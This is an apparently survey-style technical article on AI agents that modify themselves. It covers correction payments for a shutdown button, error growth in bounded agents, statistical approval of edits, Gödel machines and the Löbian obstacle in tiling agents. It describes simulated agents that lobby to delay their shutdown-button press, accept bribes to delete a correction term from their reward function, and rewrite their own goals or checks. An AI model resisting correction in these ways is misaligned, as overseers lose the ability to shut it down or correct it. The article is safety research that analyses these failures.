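$$f_c = V(\text{rewards if nobody had pressed}) - V(\text{rewards after the press})$$

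Suppose five steps remain and there is no discounting. Petrol cars would have earned another 100 and electric cars will earn 50, so the compensation is 50 and the agent gets 100 either way. Lobbying would now mean making one fewer car for no gain. In the simulations, the corrected agent never lobbied, even when one lobbying action could have moved the button press by five steps, and it switched to electric cars after step 6.

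Because the payment is part of the reward function, the agent has a reason to keep it. Holtman checked this by offering the agent, at step 3, an action that built the usual petrol cars and also changed one number in its reward function. He found that the agent avoids creating a successor whose reward function is "materially different" from its own, meaning that it would lead the successor to choose actions that no longer maximize the original function.

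| Number changed | New values the agent accepted or declined indifferently | New values it always refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an electric car before the press (originally 1) | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 2, 2.5, 3 |
| Reward for a petrol car after the press (originally −2) | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2 |

Before the press, petrol cars earn 2 each, so a successor that values electric cars at 1.5 still builds petrol ones. A successor that values electric cars at 2 would be indifferent and might build them, although they are worth less under the original utility function. After the press, the agent should build electric cars, which earn 1 each, so the edit does no harm until it raises the value of petrol cars to 1.

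Holtman's criterion avoids a weakness of the checksum, which would flag the harmless change from 1 to 1.5 and miss a veto module installed elsewhere. But the criterion depends on what the agent expects to happen. Suppose that after the change to 1.5, someone unexpectedly installs equipment that lets the factory build 15 electric cars in the time it takes to build ten petrol ones. Under the original rewards, the petrol cars are still better, at 20 against 15. Under the edited rewards, the electric cars are worth 22.5, so the successor builds those. An agent that had given this equipment any chance of arriving would have refused the edit. Holtman's agent is indifferent to the edit because it knows its future perfectly and need not consider equipment that never comes. An agent with a false but confident picture of the future would be just as indifferent and would end up with the wrong successor.

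The agent can also give up its reward function knowingly. Holtman imagined a Cat that appears just before step 3 and offers new petrol cars if the agent will delete the correction payment from its reward function. The agent refused bribes of up to four cars and accepted six or more. Its successor, which no longer had the payment, went straight back to lobbying. The Cat is a clear case of a world that reacts to edits, which is what modification-independence excludes, so the result is compatible with Theorem 16. (No choice of the agent's matters if the world contains Holtman's other creature, an unstoppable Weasel that chews through the wiring and scrambles the reward function.)

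An obvious defence is to penalise the agent for any change to its reward function. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent refused an offer of 5,004 cars to change the function but accepted 5,006. The penalty cancels the value of the first 5,000 cars, at 2 each, and the agent judges the rest as it would without a penalty. An agent with too large a penalty would put a lot of resources into protecting its reward function from remote dangers such as giant meteorites. Anyone who threatened to edit the function could also extort cars from the agent, even if the threat wasn't very believable. And because the penalty applies to every change, it loses the advantage of letting harmless edits through.

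Holtman acknowledges that only the reward function is inside the agent's world. The parts that predict the future and search for the best action stay outside, where nothing can alter them. He suggests that more of these parts could move inside and that the same kind of proof would work. But his current agent has no more protection against corrupted forecasts than the realistic chess agent.

### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

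The theorems describe what agents with particular value functions will do. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (July 2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler treat goal preservation as a question about rationality. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The prediction that almost any superintelligence will guard its goals is supposed to hold whatever those goals are, so it relies on means-rationality alone. They argue that means-rationality does not support that prediction.

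Suppose Anna wants to plant a tree on Tuesday but gives up this goal on Monday night. By their argument, not planting it on Tuesday isn't a failure, because she no longer has the goal. One can object that she made her mistake on Monday night, when she still wanted to plant the tree and knew she would do so only if she kept wanting to. Keeping the goal was therefore a means to planting the tree, and she didn't take it.

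The philosophers answer that a goal is an exception among the means to achieving it, because giving it up need not be irrational. If Anna had given away her only spade on Monday, she would have been irrational, because on Tuesday she would still have had the goal but no way to achieve it. If she gives up the goal itself, she is never in the position of having the goal and failing at it.

This answer has some force if means-rationality requires, as is often said, that a person either take the necessary means or give up the end. Anna meets that requirement by giving up the end. But an agent that scores its options by its present utility function would avoid losing the goal just as it would avoid losing the spade, since either loss would lead to a future without a tree.

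An agent that treated the two losses differently would have to count a failure only if it still had the goal when it failed. This is close to the hedonistic way of scoring outcomes. A chess agent that scored outcomes this way would have a reason to stop wanting to win, because losing would then no longer count as a failure.

The argument about Anna doesn't depend on her being short-sighted, since she can foresee Tuesday perfectly well, but some readers took it to be about agents that look only one step ahead. An agent's planning horizon does affect what it will do. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, and one of them also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. An agent that counts only this step's paperclips is indifferent between them. An agent that also counts the next five steps, at ten paperclips each, rejects the goal change because it would mean 50 fewer paperclips.

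In an online discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that AI systems may plausibly have preferences that preserve themselves, in the sense that the systems judge all later states by their present values. He said the paper has "a narrow target", the argument that instrumental rationality by itself leads to goal preservation.

The theorems support him on that narrower point. The hedonistic and ignorant agents perfectly maximize their own value functions, yet neither preserves its goal. Goal preservation comes from the realistic value function, so predicting it for a given system requires evidence that the system evaluates its future that way. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to examine more generally whether agents with very different desires would pursue common means, including preserving those desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), his analysis still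 finds a bias towards preserving desires. Such a bias makes goal preservation more likely in an agent whose design is unknown, but some agents could still give up their goals.

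## When action selection is slightly imperfect

Theorem 16 concerns an agent that always picks the best action, and so never installs a successor worse than itself. No real agent chooses that well. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds small errors to the model of Everitt and colleagues. It proves that when an agent can rewrite itself, the damage from small errors in choosing actions can grow exponentially, while the damage from small errors in utilities or beliefs stays constant.

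### Four small errors

Tětek and colleagues studied four kinds of imperfect agent:

- An ε-optimizer has correct utilities and beliefs, but may choose an action worth up to ε less than the best one.
- An ε-misaligned agent chooses perfectly by a utility function that can be off by up to ε at each step.
- An ε-ignorant agent chooses perfectly by beliefs that can be off by up to ε about what it will observe next. (This is a different fault from that of Everitt's ignorant agent, which fails to predict how its successor will act.)
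- An impatient agent chooses perfectly but discounts the future too steeply.

The loss at step $t$ is the utility the agent can expect to miss from then on. Tětek and colleagues discount steps after $t$ but not $t$ itself, so a disaster at step 1,000 counts as much as one at step 1. The table gives the largest possible losses for the first three agents. The last column uses ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so the most any agent can earn is 10.

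| Error | Largest loss at step $t$ | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | $\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, all 10 by step 67 |
| Inaccurate utility | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 at every step |
| Inaccurate belief | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | about 1.65 at every step |

### How a tolerated loss grows

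Suppose an agent can earn 1 or 0 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and considers an edit that would make it earn 1 through step 66 and 0 forever after. Measured from step 67, the edit loses the agent everything it could still have earned, which is 10. Measured from step 1, the loss is only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or just under 0.01, so an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 may accept the edit. By step 57, the expected loss has grown to about 3.5. The agent's utility function never changed, and the agent foresaw exactly what the edit would do.

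The proof of the general bound is short. If the agent expects to lose δ at step $t$, that loss is worth $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. An ε-optimizer accepts at most ε, so

$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can accept a successor with a tolerance of 0.0111, because a loss of 0.0111 at the next step is discounted to 0.01 now. That successor can accept one with a tolerance of 0.0123, and so on. The tolerance grows by about 11% with each successor and doubles roughly every 6.6 steps.

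Choosing more accurately only delays the collapse. If ε were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the agent could still lose everything by step 154. Each tenfold reduction in ε delays it by about 22 steps.

An ordinary planner could make this kind of error if it saved computation by ignoring everything after step 66. The ignored steps are worth less than 0.01 at step 1, so the planner is an ε-optimizer, and it would accept the harmful edit for even a tiny immediate benefit. If it couldn't modify itself, it would look one step further ahead each time it planned, and would avoid the collapse once step 67 came into view. But if the edit has replaced the planner with a fixed list of actions, the agent can no longer detect the problem and change course.

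A policy that cannot be edited might also contain an instruction to stop working at step 67, and it too would be an ε-optimizer at step 1. The comparison between the two kinds of agent therefore depends on assuming that the fixed agent stays within ε in every situation it meets. For a self-modifying agent, the corresponding invariant would require every successor to be within ε when it takes over. The harmful edit breaks this invariant immediately, because the expected loss is 0.0106 by step 2. However, an agent whose comparisons can be wrong by 0.01 cannot reliably tell 0.0106 from 0.01. Tětek and colleagues similarly note that knowing its own ε would not necessarily help an agent, because its reasoning about ε would contain errors of the same size.

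The bound applies to the average loss, and an agent can lose everything much sooner in an unlikely case. Suppose the agent's first observation is an unusual one with probability 0.001. It could install a successor that acts well after the usual observation and earns nothing after the unusual one. In the unlucky case this costs 9 as seen from step 1, but the average cost is 0.009, which the agent tolerates. (The paper attaches the fault to the common observation, which must be a slip, since the average cost would then be almost 9.)

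### Why the other losses stay constant

An agent that perfectly optimizes slightly wrong utilities never installs a successor that it rates lower than itself, so it preserves its original mistake without adding to it. Suppose one action is truly worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99. It may take the worse action every time, and its discounted losses of 0.02 per step add up to 0.2. If the errors are random instead, with each utility equally likely to be 0.01 too high or too low, the expected loss in a similar example is smaller but still 0.05.

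Errors of belief do more harm because they accumulate within each forecast. If the agent's one-step predictions can be off by 1%, its ten-step predictions can be off by almost 10%. But the errors don't accumulate over the agent's lifetime, since each new forecast starts from what has actually happened.

Tětek and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step until a failure occurs, and 0 from then on. Careful actions never cause a failure, while each careless action causes one with probability 0.02. The agent believes that every action, whether careful or careless, has a 0.01 probability of causing a failure, so it sees no reason to be careful. Always acting carelessly lowers its expected return by about 1.5 from a possible 10.

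A constant loss can still be very large, as the impatient agent shows. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can have full utility for seven steps and none afterwards, or none for seven steps and full utility from then on. The agent takes the first option because, with its own discount factor, that option is worth 5.2 and the second is worth 4.8. With the correct factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

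In general, if $\gamma^*$ is the correct factor and $k$ is $-1/\log_2\gamma$ rounded up, the impatient agent's loss is at most

$$D(\gamma^*) - \left(\frac{\gamma^*}{\gamma}\right)^{k-1} D(\gamma), \qquad \text{where } D(x) = \frac{x^k + x^{k-1} - 1}{1-x}.$$

With these two factors, $k$ is 7 and the limit is about 87 out of 100.

If an agent has all four faults, the bounds add up, and only the part due to imperfect choice grows over time. Making the agent more patient slows that growth. With γ at 0.99, an ε-optimizer takes 918 steps to lose everything instead of 67. But a patient agent relies on longer forecasts, so the limit on the loss from a 1% error in its beliefs rises from about 17% of the attainable utility to over 99%. The true worst case may be up to half as bad, and in the example with the careless action, the loss would be about 66%. Designers would therefore want an agent to be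 patient if they trust its forecasts more than its choices, and to discount more if they trust its choices more.

### Small errors of belief and the dogmatic prior

Tětek and colleagues find that slightly wrong beliefs do limited damage, but they define "slightly wrong" strictly. For every history and every action, including actions the agent never takes, they compare the agent's probabilities for the next observation with the correct ones. The error is the largest difference between the agent's probability and the correct probability for any set of observations. An ε-ignorant agent's error must be at most ε in every comparison. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy without contradicting this finding, because the prior's error is not small by this definition.

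The dogmatic agent in the earlier example is far outside this limit. It assigns a probability of about 0.91 to getting no reward if it departs from its policy. If departing would in fact bring full reward, its error for that action is at least 0.91. With γ at 0.9, the bound is consistent with a total loss once the error reaches about 0.11, so it offers no protection against dogmatism.

Designers cannot establish that an agent's beliefs meet the condition by watching its forecasts, because accurate forecasts about the actions it takes generally don't extend to those it doesn't take, as Leike and Hutter note of AIXI. The constant bound on belief errors is therefore useful only to designers who have an independent reason to trust the agent's beliefs about untried actions.

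### What the worst case assumes

Tětek and colleagues' bound describes the most harmful edit that the agent's tolerance permits. They don't claim that every ε-optimizer will deteriorate this quickly, and an agent with random errors would seldom make an edit whose damage was so precisely timed. They calculated average losses for random errors in utilities and beliefs, but not for random errors in choice, where the difference between average and worst-case losses might matter most. They suggest a full probabilistic analysis as future work.

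The growth also depends on discounting, which Tětek and colleagues called "the culprit" in slides for a 2021 workshop. Someone who really cares 10% less about each successive step has lost only 0.01 by their own standards. The problem arises when designers discount for convenience, for example because planning far ahead takes too much computation, but still care about the distant future. If an agent had a finite lifetime and gave every step equal weight, the same proof would limit its expected loss to ε at every step.

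The model lets the agent make any edit at any time. Restricting what edits can do would be more useful than restricting their number, since a single edit can install a policy that fails at step 67. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that rewrite their own learning algorithms, and proposes a cap on the total change from all updates. The cap keeps learning reliable by limiting the gap between an agent's performance on its training data and on new data, but it doesn't stop the agent from reliably learning the wrong goal.

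Tětek and colleagues also assume that nobody outside the agent can correct it, which may be their most important assumption. If operators restored the original policy after every 20 steps, the expected loss could reach only about 0.07. Even if operators waited for the collapse at step 67 and restored the policy at step 70, they would lose only three steps of work, as long as the collapse did no lasting harm.

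But an edit could also make correction less effective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent can change what it is able to represent, how it learns or which edits it accepts, it can keep performing well in the short term while becoming harder to correct later.

### Testing each edit

Regulators of medical software face a similar problem called bio-creep, in which a series of approved updates gradually makes a product worse. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the errors of separate approval tests can accumulate. In simulations for *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that didn't control the overall error rate. Two rules that did control it limited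 bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to self-modifying systems. A proposed change must beat the current version in a statistical test on fresh data, and the tests share a fixed error budget. If the budget is 5%, the first test may have a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second about 0.8% and the tenth about 0.05%. The probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement then stays below 5%, however many changes the system proposes.

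In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted how finely it divided the range in numerical integration problems. When it adopted any change that looked better in eight comparisons, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change for the worse. With the shared error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change did equally well with fewer comparisons, so the experiment supports careful testing more than it supports the shared budget.

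The budget also makes later improvements harder to accept. In a simulated setting, Wu and colleagues calculated that a test had about a 29% chance of detecting a modest improvement with a 5% error allowance, but less than a 5% chance with the smaller allowance given to the tenth test.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that edit the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Its rule accepts an edit only if the gains on tasks the agent had failed outweigh the possible losses on the others. For example, if the agent fails 30% of its tasks and the rule permits an average change of 0.02 on the rest, the gains must raise the overall average by more than 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, plus a margin for measurement error. With high probability, the guaranteed gains from successive edits then add up.

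The rule eventually blocks further progress because it counts every permitted change as a possible loss. Suppose the agent fails 5% of its tasks, the permitted change is still 0.02, and the measurement errors total 0.03. Once the agent's average score reaches about 0.95 out of 1, no other edit can pass the rule, even a good one.

These tests prevent small losses from accumulating, but they may miss damage that comes later. An edit that made the agent slightly better now but useless from step 67 could pass a test of its present performance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate doesn't compare the system's whole future with and without a change. Their guarantee also requires an evaluator, test data and error budget that the agent cannot rewrite. A certificate from the existing evaluator isn't enough to justify changing that evaluator, so someone has to supply a separate argument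 that the change is safe.

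## Rewrites that must be proved: the Gödel machine and tiling agents

A proof could give an agent more assurance about an edit than a statistical test can. If an agent rewrote itself only after proving that the rewrite would raise its utility over the rest of its existence, it would never make a harmful edit, as long as the assumptions behind its proofs were true.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent of this kind and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how to write self-referential statements in a formal system. A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run in parallel. The first, a problem solver, deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The second, a proof searcher, looks for improvements to the machine's code, including the code of the proof searcher itself.

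The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer stores in the machine. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the rewards for certain inputs and the costs of computing and acting
- what the designer knows or assumes about the environment
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and handling strings of symbols
- the machine's initial state, including the text of its own starting program
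- the utility function

The searcher generates candidate replacement programs together with proofs about them. It can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something it has just read from the machine's memory, so it cannot insert an invalid step. The machine runs a candidate only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified form, this is

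$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1),$$

where $u$ is the expected total reward from that time to the end of the machine's life.

The right-hand side is the value of not switching now, which includes the value of later rewrites, because an unchanged machine would go on searching. Suppose the machine would earn 50 if it never changed, 70 if it ran a certain candidate now, and 90, after subtracting what it loses by waiting, if it ran a better candidate that it is going to find later. Not switching is then worth 90, so the target theorem for the present candidate is false. If that candidate left the searcher in place, though, the machine could adopt it now and the better one later, which would raise the value of switching. Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 states that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that it is worth more than waiting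 for any alternative the searcher could produce.

The left-hand side covers everything the new program will do, including its later rewrites. The machine therefore judges rewrites as Everitt's realistic agent does, using its present utility function and taking its successor's behaviour into account. If an edit would make the machine useless from step 67 onwards, the machine counts that loss when it evaluates the edit.

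### A proof condition instead of a lock

A replacement program may rewrite almost anything in the machine, including the problem solver, the searcher, the axioms, the target theorem and the utility function. The only exceptions are a few variables that the hardware controls, such as the clock. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the switch is useful according to its current function. The chess agent's "always 1" edit would fail this test, because it is worth less under the original goal than leaving the function alone.

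The proof requirement also blocks faults that locking the utility function does not prevent. A Gödel machine with true axioms could not prove that the make/idle agent's bad forecast or its veto module was an improvement. Because the theorem is about running the whole new program, the designer doesn't have to list the components that might interfere with the goal. This is close to the constraint Yudkowsky asked for.

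Even the proof searcher has no special protection from rewrites. In *2006* (2007), an overview of the field, Schmidhuber points out that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the searcher. For example, if the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible forever, it may delete most of its software. Nothing would then check later changes, so the proof that permitted the deletion must be right about the machine's whole future. Schmidhuber expects that most machines would keep the searcher and only speed up parts of it.

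The proof condition applies to rewrites but not to ordinary actions. Until the first rewrite, the original problem solver chooses what the machine does, using whatever method it came with. If someone changed the utility axioms during this period, the machine would act exactly as before, so its stored goal would not yet affect its ordinary behaviour. A problem solver controlling a Mars rover could also drive it over a rock that wrecks its computer, since driving needs no proof.

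This period could be long. The searcher runs every possible proof-writing program in turn and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Suppose the program that finds the right proof needs only 1,000 steps but is 100 bits long, and each bit halves its share. The searcher might then need about $10^{33}$ steps, which would take a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second about 40 million years. Schmidhuber's guarantee for the searcher ignores constant factors of this kind. Some proofs should be much easier to find, since the machine only has to show which option is better and not by how much. Doubling the speed of a subroutine, for instance, is usually worth the moment it takes to install the change. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, tests its rewrites instead of proving them.)

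### If the axioms are false

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose an environment axiom states that pressing a certain lever always brings a reward, but the lever stops working after an hour. The machine might prove that it should replace all its software with a loop that presses the lever. The proof would be valid and would use the utility function correctly, but the machine would keep pressing the lever for the rest of its life, even after it stopped working.

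If the machine kept its searcher, it would detect that the lever had failed, and the result could be worse. The searcher may use anything it reads from memory as a theorem, so it could now prove both that the lever gave a reward and that it didn't. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the searcher could prove the target theorem for any candidate, and the machine would run whichever one came up first.

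Schmidhuber notes that axioms about probabilities avoid this problem, because a failure doesn't contradict a prediction that was less than certain. But such an axiom can stay wrong indefinitely. If it gives each press of the lever an independent 0.999 chance of a reward, a hundred failures in a row have a probability of $10^{-300}$, and the machine will still expect a reward from the next press. To learn from the failures, it needs axioms that also give some weight to other hypotheses about the lever. The designer therefore has to supply a prior, and nothing in the Gödel machine keeps that prior from being dogmatic.

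The machine can also be wrong about what it is meant to value. Schmidhuber's usual utility function adds up the rewards the machine receives as inputs, so a machine that could prove a delusion box works would have good reason to use one.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

To prove that a rewrite is good for the rest of its existence, an agent has to reason about a successor that may learn new things, solve problems the agent couldn't, and rewrite itself again. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They simplified it by leaving out probabilities. Their agents reason in a formal theory $T$, which includes the usual axioms of arithmetic, and have a goal $G$ that they either achieve or don't.

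The agent follows one rule. If $b$ is the statement that a certain action happens, the agent may take that action only after proving that it achieves the goal:

$$T \vdash (b \to G)$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must prove that building it achieves the goal. The design "tiles" if an agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule in the same theory, just as identical tiles can continue a pattern across a floor.

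The agent should not have to predict exactly what its successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Someone who could predict every move of a chess champion could play just as well, and an agent that could predict every action of its successor would gain little by building it. The programmers of a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves, but they know that it searches for moves that lead to a win. An agent likewise has to base its trust in its successor on how the successor chooses actions.

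Suppose an agent runs a reactor and its goal is to keep the core cool. It considers building a faster successor to control the valves, which have 1,000 possible settings. Of these, 990 keep the core cool and 10 would melt it, but the agent hasn't worked out which are which. From the successor's design, it can see that the successor will use a setting only after proving in $T$ that the setting is safe. Writing $\Box_T\,\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", the agent knows that for every setting,

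$$b \to \Box_T(b \to G).$$

But its rule requires a proof of $b \to G$, that if the successor uses the setting, the core stays cool. To get from one to the other, the agent needs

$$\Box_T(b \to G) \to (b \to G).$$

In words, if the successor can prove that a setting is safe, then the setting is safe. An engineer who trusts $T$ would accept this immediately, but the agent has to prove it within $T$.

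### How Löb's theorem blocks the proof

The logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s that if $T$ proves $\Box_T\,\varphi \to \varphi$ for some statement $\varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\varphi$. A theory that cannot prove a statement therefore also cannot prove that the statement would be true if the theory proved it.

The argument uses the fact that a theory as strong as arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. If $T$ proves something, it can also prove that it does. $T$ can also prove that this is so, and that whatever follows from provable statements is provable. Leaving out the subscript, the steps are:

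1. Construct a sentence $L$ for which $T$ proves $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi)$. Informally, $L$ reads "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$".
2. $T$ can prove that one half of this equivalence is provable: $\Box(L \to (\Box L \to \varphi))$.
3. It follows that $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box\varphi)$.
4. $T$ also proves $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$. Combining this with step 3 gives $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
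5. Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. With step 4, this gives $\Box L \to \varphi$.
6. By step 1, $\Box L \to \varphi$ is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has proved $L$.
7. Since $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$.
8. Steps 5 and 7 together give $\varphi$.

The argument works whether or not $\varphi$ is true. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the supposition in step 5 amounts to saying that $T$ proves its own consistency, and the conclusion is that $T$ is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

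Let $\varphi$ be the statement that a particular one of the ten dangerous valve settings keeps the core cool. If the agent could prove that $T$ is trustworthy about this setting, $T$ would prove the setting safe, and any agent using $T$ would be allowed to choose it and melt the core. For the 990 good settings, the agent can prove that $T$ is trustworthy only where $T$ proves the setting safe anyway. An agent that follows the rule strictly therefore cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory unless it checks the successor's choices one by one, which is the work it wanted the successor to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

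The obstacle does not loosen the goal's hold on the agent. An agent that cannot prove its successor trustworthy simply doesn't build it, so it keeps its goal and stops improving. The danger comes from relaxing the rule carelessly. A designer might let the agent take an action if it is safe, or if $T$ proves that it is acceptable under this same rule:

$$\psi(b) \leftrightarrow \text{Safe}(b) \lor \Box_T\,\psi(b)$$

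The definition makes $\Box_T\,\psi(b) \to \psi(b)$ provable for every action $b$. By Löb's theorem, $\psi(b)$ is then provable for every action too, so the agent would accept all 1,000 valve settings, even though the definition seems to depend ultimately on real safety.

The Gödel machine faces a similar difficulty. When it compares switching with waiting, it may have to assess rewrites that a future searcher will make based on proofs not yet found. If it cannot predict those rewrites, it needs a general assurance that rewrites proved useful are in fact useful, and it cannot prove this about its own axioms. Theorem 4.1 still holds, because it covers only the rewrites that the machine proves useful, but there may be far fewer of those than Schmidhuber's description suggests.

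### Successors that use weaker theories

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_2$ adds the same axioms about $T_1$, and so on. Löb's theorem permits this because the axioms added to each theory cover only what the theory below it proves. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$.

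After five successors the agent is down to $T_0$ and can go no further. Starting with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ only postpones this, and an infinite supply of theories doesn't prevent it. An agent whose theory justifies trusting every numbered theory could approve a successor that uses any of them, but that successor would have to use a particular one, such as $T_{5{,}000}$, and later successors would have to use lower-numbered ones. Logicians can extend the sequence further using infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals comes to an end.

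Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. Every strategy eventually kills every hydra. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. $T_1$ can prove the general statement because it accepts the conclusions of all those separate proofs as true. An agent that used $T_1$ could therefore approve a plan that depended on the general statement, but its successor could not.

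### Constructions that do not run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for theories that could be passed on indefinitely. Suppose the theories $S_0, S_1, S_2, \ldots$ all contain ordinary arithmetic, and each one proves that whatever the next one proves is true. No theory is assumed to prove this about itself, but $S_0$ can. Raising every index by one turns a proof in $S_0$ into a proof in $S_1$, and $S_0$ can prove that this works. It can therefore prove that whatever it proves, at least about matters that don't involve the indices, is also provable in $S_1$ and so is true. By Löb's theorem, $S_0$ is then inconsistent.

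The repair is to make each theory's trust conditional:

$$\psi(n) \to (\Box_{S_{n+1}}\,\varphi \to \varphi)$$

Here $\psi(n)$ states that the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. Checking any particular number is a finite calculation. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every number passes and each theory can rely on the next. But $S_0$ cannot prove that every number passes, so the argument that raises all the indices cannot be carried out in $S_0$. The sequence never ends, and no successor uses a theory weaker than ordinary arithmetic.

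The drawback is that $S_0$ proves a false theorem. It can prove that if every number passed, $S_0$ would be inconsistent, so it also proves that some number fails. An agent that used $S_0$ would therefore be sure that ZF contains a contradiction. Suppose the agent's goal is that a button eventually gets pressed, and it can start a program that checks each number in turn and presses the button when it finds a contradiction in ZF. The agent can prove that starting the program achieves the goal, so its rule permits the action. If ZF is consistent, the program will run forever without pressing the button. The agent will then have failed because of a false belief, even though it kept its goal and followed its rule.

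In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013), the logician Benja Fallenstein removed the false theorem. A sound theory proves only true statements. A consistent theory may still prove false ones, but knowing that it is consistent is enough to trust its proofs that a program will never do some particular thing.

In another construction, called parametric polymorphism, the agent and its successor use exactly the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a symbol $\kappa$, which stands for some whole number that the theory doesn't specify, and an axiom:

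$$\kappa > 0 \to \big(\Box\,\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

If the theory proves something about $\kappa$, the agent may conclude the same thing about $\kappa - 1$, provided $\kappa$ isn't 0. This axiom leads to no contradiction, because it has no effect when $\kappa$ is 0, and if the theory holds when $\kappa$ is $n$, it also holds when $\kappa$ is $n + 1$.

To use the axiom, the reactor agent needs a slightly different rule. At time $t$, it may act only if it can prove that the core won't melt before time $t + \kappa$. Its successor takes over at $t + 1$ and will act only on a proof that the core won't melt before $t + 1 + \kappa$. The agent replaces $\kappa$ with $\kappa - 1$ and concludes that the core won't melt before $t + \kappa$, which is the condition its own rule requires. If $\kappa$ is 0, it only has to show that the core hasn't melted yet. The successor can approve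 its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely. Since $\kappa$ could be any whole number, a designer outside the system can infer that the core stays safe for any number of steps.

It is hard to say what $\kappa$ means to the agent, or what believing a theory that contains it would involve. The method also works better for goals of avoiding something for a period than for goals of eventually achieving something. Fallenstein found that successors still lose mathematical strength in one formal version of the method. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered their constructions as evidence that the obstacle isn't absolute, and did not propose building agents that reason this way.

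The mathematician Nik Weaver changed the logic instead, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. His systems have a notion of assertibility and can in effect verify their own soundness, but they lack the usual assumption that a statement is either assertible or not.

A designer could also avoid the obstacle by leaving one layer of the agent fixed. The agent would then never have to approve a replacement for the layer that does the approving. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post that invites researchers to work on tiling, was more enthusiastic about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets everything below it become very powerful. The commenter thought this might make it easier to prove that the system has desirable properties, but still considered the Löbian obstacle important for systems that improve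 every part of themselves. (Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs need a different account of trust.)

### Whether verification is possible at all

A more sweeping objection is that nobody can verify the safety of a sufficiently general program. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Gumbau Mezquita argues that this holds for both fixed systems and systems that rewrite themselves.

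For a fixed system, he relies mainly on Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can tell correctly, for every possible program, whether it never gives a dangerous answer. The same is true of any other property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. An algorithm can check a particular finite system by going through all its states, but there may be far too many. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions. To certify that a property holds across all finite systems, an algorithm would have to solve a problem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved unsolvable in 1950.

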